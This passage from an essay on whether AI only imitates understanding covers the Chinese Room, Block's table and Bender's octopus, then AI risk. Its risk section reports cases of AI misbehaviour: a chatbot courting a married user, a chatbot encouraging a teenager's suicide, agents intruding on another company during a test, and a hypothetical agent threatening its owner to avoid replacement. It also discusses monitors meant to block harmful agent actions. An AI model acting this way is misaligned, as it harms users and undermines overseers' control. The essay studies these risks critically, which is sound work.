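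One of her examples is a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct total is 190 because size doesn't affect the count, but subtracting the small ones gives 185. All the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added. A model that had learned the intended method should have ignored them.

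Mitchell also gives reasons why a high score can mislead. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the earlier problems. A network that classified skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did. And people who write exams for humans assume that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet.

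A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, started a dispute in June 2025. It contains the Tower of Hanoi experiment in which models failed at eight rings without using code. Critics replied that the test penalised models for slips in very long answers, and that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The arithmetic partly supports them, since even a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete all 255 moves in only 8% of attempts. But the procedure is the same for any number of rings, and a conventional program carries it out without slips. The results were therefore good evidence that the models were unreliable over long sequences, but only weak evidence that they couldn't reason.

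Both Apple studies tested outdated models, so they can't establish how the models of late 2026 handle padded problems or long puzzles. But there is more recent evidence of uneven performance. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness may account for some of that drop, as it did for Astra. Among the leading models, Astra's poor note-taking is the best-documented weakness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were complaining of failures in GPT-6.2 just as it reached 100%, but complaints are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

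### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In a 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that current AI models are generally intelligent. They based this on the range of things the models do at least as well as a competent person. They argued that people can be intelligent without being free of mistakes or good at everything, and they saw no reason to demand more of a machine.

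Mitchell reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. She accepts that AI models can replace human intelligence in some areas, but she concludes from their strange errors that any internal models of the world they have are unlike ours. She also thinks benchmark scores rarely predict how well a system will do in real settings. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her proposal to study AI the way psychologists study babies and animals, with experiments designed to rule out other explanations for a success.

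Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long its training. This claim applies less directly to models that also learn from images and from rewards for what they do. Gary Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which put GPT-5 at 57%. His own definition of AGI requires intelligence about as reliable as a person's.

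The two sides disagree more about what counts as general intelligence than about what models can do. If being good at a wide range of tasks is enough, Chen and his co-authors have a strong case, and the ARC-AGI-3 results have made it stronger. If a system must also have no severe weaknesses, GPT-5 clearly fell short in 2025. Judging its successors by that standard would require new scores on the same ten abilities, especially long-term memory. Under either standard, "human-level" is an awkward description of a system that can beat most people at an unfamiliar game but then fail to record how it did so.

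## Is imitating understanding different from having it?

Chen and his co-authors disagree with Mitchell about whether current AI is intelligent, but both sides base their arguments on what the systems do. Searle thought that performance alone could never settle the matter, because a computer might answer every question as well as a person does and still understand nothing. His Chinese Room thought experiment is the best-known argument for this view.

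### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters mean nothing to him. People outside send in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing some of them back. Unknown to him, the first batch is background information, the second is a story, the third contains questions about the story, and the rules are a computer program. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To someone outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

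The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The Chinese room argument covers LLMs too, since a person could in principle do all of a network's arithmetic on paper. A model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so someone who did one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token. That person would presumably still know no Chinese at the end. But our sense that nothing else in the room could understand Chinese comes from picturing a man with a rule book, which is a poor guide to a calculation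 of this size.

### Could something other than the man understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, leave the room and do the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which word means "hamburger", so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

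This last step is weak, because part of a person may be able to do something that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which he says depends on parts of the brain solving equations that most players couldn't solve on paper. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagines people outside the room asking "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would reflect beliefs and memories that came from the program rather than from Searle, so if running it creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a second mind. This argument, called the virtual mind reply, changes the first premise so that strong AI claims only that running the program creates something that understands Chinese.

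Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good, and that whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. That is fair, but he had no independent evidence that the system lacks understanding, so this part of the argument is a stalemate. He also complained that the systems reply would make minds too common, since we can describe even a stomach as processing information. This objection seems less serious, because a stomach doesn't answer questions as the system does.

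According to the robot reply, people learn what a hamburger is by seeing, making and eating hamburgers, and a computer with a camera, arms and legs might connect its symbols to things in the same way. Searle answers that the man in the room could control the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he handed back would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes. Searle adds that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, because they admit that running a program isn't enough without the right connections to the world.

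Other critics proposed a program that simulates every firing neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They saw little reason to deny that the simulation understands Chinese if the speaker does. Searle answers this brain-simulator reply by replacing the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons). A man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out. Searle finds it absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies only the pattern of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to cause mental states.

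But he doesn't explain what gives the brain that power. He compares it to photosynthesis and says that whether other materials could have the same power is an empirical question. This is the biggest gap in his position, because unless we know which properties of neurons matter, we can't tell whether a computer chip lacks them.

Searle also considered a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved indistinguishably from a human. He agreed that people would be unable to resist believing the robot had a mind. But he thought they should drop that belief once they learned it was running a program, so nothing the robot did could prove him wrong.

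### Storms and sums

A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. Searle sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to actually understand anything.

The comparison works for storms because a storm is made of physical things, such as wind and water. Suppose instead that a program simulates, gear by gear, a mechanical adding machine working out 17 + 25. The simulated gears aren't physical, but the answer is still 42, and a shopkeeper could use it to charge a customer. The simulation produces a real sum because a sum is a number, whether it is represented in brass, ink or electric charge.

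Games and translations are like sums in this respect. Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that they are about chess. If the instructions lead to checkmate, that person has still won the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to each other for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking, but the students did translate the sentence.

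The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as including the view that even a computer's calculation is "only as-if calculation". Searle, however, granted that his adding machine had "calculating capacities". He denied that a computer has any idea that the symbol "4" means four. So a simulation of someone doing arithmetic reproduces the part that gets the right answer, but this leaves open whether it also reproduces a grasp of what the numbers mean.

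In a 1990 Scientific American article, Searle described the Turing test as the idea that a computer has an ability if experts can't distinguish its performance from that of a person who has it. His examples were addition and understanding Chinese. The test seems to work for addition, at least if we only want the right answers. Understanding Chinese is harder to judge because it may involve more than giving the right answers.

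Thinking resembles a sum in some ways and perhaps a storm in others. Much of what people want from thinking is a product, such as a proof, a plan or a diagnosis. A valid proof is valid whatever produced it, and a burglar could follow a plan from a mindless program. Pain may be more like the storm. If it depends on the biology of nerves, simulating it hurts nobody. (Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of, would disagree.)

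Searle wrote that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition. This seems mistaken, because even if he was right about feelings, the storm comparison doesn't show that a simulation of problem-solving fails to solve problems.

### Block's table of answers

Even if simulated thinking can solve real problems, a system that behaves intelligently may not be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued for this distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using an imaginary machine as his example.

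The Turing test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in the 1960s, mostly looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered defining intelligence more strictly, and without judges, as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

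Block then imagined programmers writing out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that start with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

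The machine would meet the definition, at least for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know he is copying. If Block is right, two systems could behave alike in every situation while only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system.

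Unlike Searle, Block doesn't think this counts against computer programs in general. He allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. It wouldn't have to process information as people do, since he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because they did it differently. He requires only that the processing have a certain "richness", which he admits he can't define.

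*Psychologism and Behaviorism* also describes a computer that predicts what a philosopher would say by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. Block thinks this machine wouldn't be doing philosophy, though he concedes that his argument is incomplete. This case is much less convincing than the table, because the computer would have to work out each answer rather than look it up.

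*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the table machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block designed the machine so that its answers within the hour would be as sensible as a person's, so this argument needs to identify a difference in behaviour that Block's description allows.

### How big would the table be?

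There are roughly 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, according to an old estimate that Block cites. He assumes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Block also describes a smaller version, which stores only one reply to each possible remark at each point in a conversation. The total then depends only on what the other person might say, and with 50 remarks it falls to 10^750. Even if every atom in the observable universe could store one reply, the machine would run out of atoms by the sixth remark, which requires 10^90 replies.

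Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This defends his argument well, but it is no evidence that a real chatbot is a giant table of answers. On Block's figures, there are a thousand times more sensible 20-word opening remarks than parameters in a trillion-parameter network, and users often type far more than 20 words.

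The training text doesn't contain most of the answers either. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) reports that, at the time of writing, Google found no page with even the three words "tickled an echidna". An LLM that continues a sentence containing those words can't look up what usually comes next, so it has to work out a continuation from what it has learned about other phrases.

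A program that can't store every conversation could still produce its replies without intelligence. Block suggested that a fairly small store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as many real people, who get bored, misread questions and talk past each other. The number of possible conversations rules out pure storage, but not a clever mixture of storage and shortcuts, such as the partial rules that some language models use for arithmetic.

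In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque goes further and argues that some behaviour does require a mind. He replaces the Chinese Room with a simpler room, where the conversation is much easier to analyse but, he claims, still too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. Addition illustrates why this might be so. A table of all the sums of two 50-digit numbers would have about 10^100 entries, so a person with a book of realistic size would have to follow some method of adding. Levesque would count this against Searle, who could reply that the person might follow the method without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers.

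### Can text alone teach meaning?

Searle's argument is about programs in general, but Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower one in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, about what a system can learn from text. They distinguished form, the visible marks of a language, from meaning, which connects those marks to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training text contains only form, so they argued that the model cannot learn meaning from it.

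They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. The octopus manages small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

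A year later, Bender and other researchers popularised the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning, as Weizenbaum's secretary presumably did.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to the term "AI". She argues that applying it to protein-folding programs, Go programs, face recognition and LLMs creates the illusion of one technology that can learn flexibly, when these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. She accepts that one type of algorithm can learn different tasks from different data, but says each trained system is still specialised. She considers it far more problematic to search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, partly because researchers have treated very large datasets or varied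 collections of tasks as proof of generality.

She is right that we can learn little about a chatbot from a protein-folding program. But she lists translation software and LLMs as different technologies, and one LLM can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so calling it purpose-built doesn't settle how much it can do.

The octopus example also has a weakness. Small talk between two islanders contains very little information about bears, while an LLM's training text includes survival manuals, news reports and zoology textbooks. An octopus that had read all of these could probably send useful instructions, whether or not it understood the word "bear". A defender of the argument could answer that the octopus still wouldn't know what a bear is. That may be true, but the argument would then no longer give us a reason to expect the octopus to fail to help.

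Another reply is that many models now learn from pictures as well as text, and some also receive rewards for actions that succeed. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover these models, since it concerns learning from form alone. For example, they argued that a model trained only on the text of Java programs couldn't learn to execute them, because nothing in its data connected the code with what the code does. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks provides such a connection, because the reward depends on what the code does.

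Training a network on images and actions is a modern version of the robot reply, and Searle would answer it the same way. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, which he would consider just more symbols. Such training is therefore a good reply to Bender and Koller but does not answer the Chinese Room argument.

### The missing symbol in a proof

The mathematician Williamson challenges the stochastic parrot view with two guessing games in a paper he wrote to accompany a July 2026 lecture. In the first, the reader guesses a word near the start of a 1909 algebra book, which introduces a monkey called Genius. Several words would fit, so this feels like a game of statistics.

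In the second, Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician who reads only the paragraph can tell that the symbol almost certainly names a point, but not which one. Someone who also reads the previous page and knows some geometry can be almost sure which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

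"Necessarily" is too strong, since a table like Block's could contain the right symbol. But no real system could store answers to every possible proof. A model that reliably fills in the right symbols in proofs it has never seen must somehow be extracting the relevant information from those proofs, and we can reasonably call this mathematical ability.

The example doesn't show that any existing model is that good. If a proof mentions four points, a random guess will be right a quarter of the time, and guessing the most recently mentioned point might do better. Such symbols are also so rare that a model could get many of them wrong and still have a low loss. Williamson himself says it is useful but imperfect to think of a pretrained model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet. He credits later training for models' ability to produce mathematics that is "sometimes correct".

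Part of the disagreement between Bender and Williamson is about the word "understanding". Williamson's examples concern the ability to follow a proof. Searle could grant that a computer had this ability and still say that the symbols meant nothing to it.

### Which kind of mimicry sets limits?

Someone who says that a system only imitates understanding may mean that it has no mind. Searle's thesis allows a mindless program to give exactly the same answers as a native speaker, so it implies no limit on what a program can do. If he is right, a computer with no understanding could still prove new theorems or write a good novel. Looking inside the computer wouldn't refute him either, because on his view even the network that adds by rotating angles is only manipulating symbols.

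People sometimes argue that AI will never write a good novel because it has no mind. This assumes that only something with a mind can write one. Levesque accepts a similar premise for certain conversations, while Searle rejects it for conversation in Chinese. Anyone who accepts the premise must also accept that a computer that wrote a good novel would have a mind. It is inconsistent to predict that a computer will fail because it has no mind and then, when it succeeds, to say that success never required one.

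"It only imitates" can also mean that a system relies on shallow patterns. That version does predict limits, because such a system should fail where the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. To test this with Williamson's example, a researcher could take 100 unpublished proofs with four points each, hide a symbol in each one, and change an earlier line so that a different point becomes correct. A model that followed the geometry would usually change its answer to match. One that relied on the wording of the rest of the proof would tend to repeat its old answer, and one that guessed randomly among the four points would get about 25 right.

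The problem about Oliver's kiwis was a test of this kind, and anyone who suspects that a newer model has the same weakness can write new problems to check.

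## Does a system's danger depend on which kind of AI it is?

The fifth step of the mimicry claim moves from intelligence to risk. It is the inference that, if current systems only imitate, their success is no evidence about how dangerous general systems would be. To judge this, we first need to know what makes any system dangerous, and whether that depends on having a mind, having a wide range of skills or producing behaviour in a particular way.

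### Four parts of a risk

Suppose a program opens and closes the gates of a dam. How dangerous it is depends partly on what it can do, such as opening every gate at once, and on what it tends to do, for instance when a sensor fails. It also depends on what it has access to (the real gates or only a simulation) and on how exposed people are. A town just below the dam is more exposed than an empty valley, but sirens and a practised evacuation plan reduce the danger.

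The dam program could be fifty lines of hand-written code. Nobody would say it had general intelligence or a mind, yet a mistake in it could drown people. AlphaGo Zero had far more impressive abilities but could not injure anyone, because it could only output Go moves.

Whether a system has a mind also plays little part in recent classifications of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts risks along seven dimensions, including who acts, whether they intend harm and whether they act competently. It describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional harm by humans with help from a capable model, so the only intention is the attacker's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates dangerous capabilities from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks such as mass unemployment.

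*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts. Its category for AI with dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception, cyber-attack and weapons development, whether the system develops them itself or someone provides them. On average, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from such systems at 21.5%. They rated competition between developers as equally severe but less likely to end in catastrophe, at 16.6%. These figures are opinions, and their confidence intervals don't measure how well the experts can forecast.

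| Part of the risk | Does a mind matter? | Does breadth matter? | Does it matter how the system produces its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Only if some ability requires one | Yes, for harms that need several skills | Yes, for which new problems it can solve |
| What it tends to do | Perhaps, but harmful tendencies don't require one | Yes, because it meets more kinds of situation | Yes, for whether good behaviour in tests will continue |
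| What it has access to | No | Indirectly | Hardly |
| How exposed others are | No | Indirectly | Indirectly, because similar systems can fail together |

Breadth matters most when causing a harm takes several skills. To blackmail someone, a system would have to find a secret, work out what the victim would pay to keep it hidden, and write a convincing message. A program with only one of these skills needs a person to do the rest. For other harms, such as breaking into badly protected computers, one skill may be enough.

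The indirect effects come from how people use general systems. An assistant that can help with almost any task is more useful when it has access to its owner's email, files and bank account, so the owner has a reason to connect them. If thousands of companies build on the same model, a single flaw in it can affect all of their customers.

### Are imitators predictable?

In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, an opinion piece in China Daily, Edesess (2026) gives a clear version of the argument that mimicry makes AI safe. His main example is a conversation between the reporter Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After Roose asked about its dark desires, the chatbot said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Some people took this as a sign that AI can get out of control, and that a much smarter AI could do so disastrously.

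Edesess, a mathematician and economist, has a simpler explanation. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of romance novels contain similar sequences of words, and the chatbot had learned from its training text which words were likely to follow a prompt. It therefore did "precisely what it was designed to do". He thinks anyone who understands this will see that AI responses are "predictable and not inherently dangerous".

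He is right that the conversation is poor evidence that the chatbot felt love or had any plan. People who point only to a chatbot's strange remarks also leave out most of the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

But Edesess uses "designed" in two senses. The model was trained to produce likely text, and it did. Microsoft wanted a search assistant, and no one there wanted it to break up a marriage. So a system can be misaligned while doing exactly what its training rewarded.

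"Predictable" is also too strong. The training text contains polite refusals, jokes and threats as well as declarations of love, so Edesess could have explained any of these replies the same way afterwards. To predict the reply, he would have had to say beforehand which one the chatbot would give. According to Roose, Microsoft couldn't explain the conversation even after it happened.

If an LLM can reproduce whatever people have written, it can reproduce fraudulent emails and malicious code as well as romance. Edesess's account covers only learning from text, and leaves out training that rewards a system for succeeding at a task by whatever method works. He mentions the suicide of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged. The encouragement may have been a likely continuation of the conversation, but it was still harmful. Edesess presumably wouldn't deny this, since he wants people to concentrate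 on realistic risks. His argument then shows only that such incidents don't prove malice, and a system can cause harm without malice.

### Competence without consciousness

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that consciousness makes no difference to this kind of danger. Suppose you analyse a program and find that, when run, it will carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. If somebody then tells you that the program will also be conscious, your prediction of what will happen stays the same.

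A well-known comparison makes the same point. In *The threats to computing science*, a talk at a computing conference, Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He said it in passing, while complaining that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had confused the young field about its subject. The talk does not discuss dangerous AI.

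In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responded to a reader who had written that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because there was "no becoming self aware in the algorithms". Alexander replied that someone could study a submarine's blueprints and prove that nothing in its engine or reactor swims. They would be right about the concept of swimming, but the submarine could still attack them with nuclear weapons. He added that programs without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go, and he expected the same for any other ability that supposedly required it.

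The submarine comparison shows that a machine can be dangerous whether or not we say it "thinks." It doesn't show that dangerous AI is coming, because submarines already exist and their abilities are well known. Russell's example likewise assumes a program that can already carry out its plan, so someone could accept everything Russell says about consciousness and still doubt that any program will ever have that ability.

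Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, since a system might acquire resources or keep itself running just because this helps with its task. But they say this doesn't mean every capable system will do so. They also treat each stage of a possible disaster as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A system would have to cause serious harm, the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and recovery would have to be impossible. Even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild.

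The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post in 2021 that AI had progressed mainly on narrow tasks, without "anything close to true reasoning", but was already doing damage, for instance by helping authoritarian states watch their citizens. He concluded that people should worry about this damage and not about superintelligence. Alexander objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm is no evidence against future harm. He thought that a narrow system makes human wrongdoing more efficient, as electricity did, while a superintelligent one would be a new kind of actor. This difference is one of autonomy and ability, and doesn't depend on whether the new actor would be conscious.

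### Playing a dangerous part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots much as Edesess does but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2023, they suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. It has learned from many stories and conversations how characters speak, and it continues the conversation as a suitable character would.

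They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has a particular object in mind throughout, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off may be producing one of many characters that fit the conversation so far.

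An actor who plays a poisoner is harmless because the bottle on stage contains water. But suppose an agent that can send emails and move money reads a message saying that its owner will replace it tomorrow. Many science fiction stories describe machines that resist being switched off, so the likeliest continuation may be a threatening email to the owner. If so, the model writes the email, the scaffold sends it, and the owner receives a real threat even if nothing in the system was afraid. Shanahan and his co-authors conclude that an agent playing a character who wants to survive could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat.

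This conceptual argument shows that imitation gives no protection, but it doesn't show how often a model would take on such a part. Because models play roles, developers can also train them to play better characters. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, is an attempt to describe one. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the rules in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

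### Limiting breadth and autonomy

Even if a system's danger doesn't depend on whether it has a mind, it may depend on how broad its abilities are. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the usual reasoning, which is that a narrow system has a narrower objective in a better-defined setting and so is less likely to get past its safeguards, while an AGI could find ways around safeguards meant for weaker systems. This is plausible for a Go program, which has no outputs it could use to stop someone from unplugging it. It is less reassuring for LLMs, which Tan lists as narrow AI alongside image recognition, because an LLM agent can write code, send messages and look for passwords, and these skills would help it get past a safeguard.

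In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single general agent. They could use many specialised services, such as one that designs circuits and another that tests them, and even developing new services could be automated. Together, the services could do any task, but none of them would need long-term goals of its own.

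The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the main objection in 2016. He argued that a system that acts on its own is often more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each step, so developers and customers will keep turning tools into agents. The spread of LLM agents since then fits his prediction.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that this pressure exists and wants laws to counter it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger is concentrated in systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A protein-folding program is highly capable but narrow, and it does nothing until someone uses it. Aguirre would let developers keep building powerful tools of this sort, but he would cap the computing power available to any one system and impose the strictest legal liability on systems with all three properties.

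In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system with broad abilities but no autonomy. It would build theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. It could also check an ordinary AI agent's proposed actions, estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking any whose probability of harm exceeds a set limit. That limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, has about a 9.5% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

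The weak point of this proposal is that a system that answers every question can easily be turned into one that acts. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, and then carry out each answer. Bengio's design might remove dangerous tendencies from the predictor, but it couldn't stop people from building that program. Limits on autonomy also do little to prevent misuse, because people can cause severe harm with systems that have hardly any autonomy, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

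Voluntary limits may not last either. Tan models a race between two developers in which a failure by either would ruin both. In a simplified version, whoever deploys first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000, and otherwise wins a prize worth 50. A developer that waits while its rival deploys has an expected loss of 100. If it deploys first instead, its 90% chance of the prize reduces that expected loss to 55. Deploying first is better by 45, and would be even if each developer stood to lose a million in a catastrophe. Yet both would be better off if neither deployed.

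The result depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy anyway and that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers who choose before the race begins can settle on mutual restraint. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and having the winner share the prize. Both remedies apply whatever kind of system is deployed.

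### Is deployment what matters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is only one source of it. They think debates about risk focus too much on the systems themselves. People decide how much power to give a system, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, they usually decide slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through such fields.

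One example is phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A model can't distinguish a marketing manager from a thief when either asks for a friendly message with a link, because the text may be identical. Training the model to refuse such requests would inconvenience many honest customers, and the thief could still write the message by hand. Spam filters, browser warnings and login systems that require more than a password work better because they protect the victim regardless of who wrote the email.

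This argument is strong for harms that have to pass through an institution with defences. A hospital can refuse to use a bad diagnostic system, however good its benchmark scores. The argument is weaker when a small group can use a system against people who never agreed to it. The developer's caution may not help in that case, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* about a change in Anthropic's security rules. According to Greenblatt, the company had said that the risks from AI able to automate a junior researcher's work don't depend on anyone stealing the model. He replied that a less careful group could use a stolen copy to speed up its own AI research.

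Agents also need fewer steps to put an ability to use. A drug company can't act on a model's suggestion until chemists have made and tested the compound, but an agent with internet access can act on its own output within seconds, even while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI later described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which include training its most advanced models without live internet access.

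Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying issue as a gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to control them. They admit that neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and they note that it could widen for a while without becoming dangerous if safeguards had enough margin. Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about how quickly control can catch up, which no definition of weak or strong AI will help to settle.

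### When unreliability protects people

Sceptics often say that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous, and the arithmetic supports them for long plans that allow no mistakes. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 0.6%.

For a short task that someone can repeat, unreliability is much less of an obstacle. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

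1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. A thief who sends fake invoices to 100 companies doesn't mind if most of them ignore it. The same system could therefore be hopeless at running a company and good enough to defraud one.

This result depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose a program has a 2% success rate because it can open only one type of lock in fifty. Trying the same lock 100 times would still give a 2% chance of opening it, while trying 100 different locks would open two on average.

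Defences that lock attackers out after failures can also reduce the danger, even if the system's abilities stay the same. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, the overall chance of success in up to 100 attempts drops from 87% to about 29%. If half of all failures lead to a lockout, it drops to about 4%.

The protection that long tasks offer also weakens if a system can correct its mistakes or start again. Suppose the system with 99% reliability on each step notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and can redo those steps. Its chance of finishing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Without any checking, five independent attempts would also give it about a 90% chance of finishing at least once. Starting again is easy for someone writing malicious software in private, but harder for someone whose first failure alerts the police.

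Unreliability also causes some dangers. A system that makes 99.9% of its decisions correctly will still make about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. Making the system more reliable will make people safer if those decisions concern drug doses, but less safe if it is helping someone plan an attack. So we can't tell what a 2% failure rate means for safety until we know what happens when the system fails and how often anyone can try again.

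### Where the distinctions do matter

Whether a system has a mind matters a great deal to how people should treat it. If a system can suffer, training it, copying it or switching it off might wrong it. The imaginary conscious machine that can only sort buttons could have a claim to decent treatment, even though it would threaten nobody. A mindless agent that could disable a power station would need much closer supervision but would have no such claim. Anyone who argues that AI is safe because it isn't conscious is confusing how a system should be treated with how much harm it could do.

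Breadth matters to forecasts because a method that carries over to new tasks is a better guide to what will come next than a program built for one task. Forecasters also need to know whether someone will combine the abilities of separate systems. If one system can find software flaws and another can write persuasive emails, connecting them may be enough to create a single agent with both skills.

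How a system produces its behaviour matters to testing. Two systems might get the same score on a safety test by refusing all 1,000 harmful requests. But if one responds to the harm in a request and the other to phrases common in safety tests, they could behave very differently when a request has unfamiliar wording.

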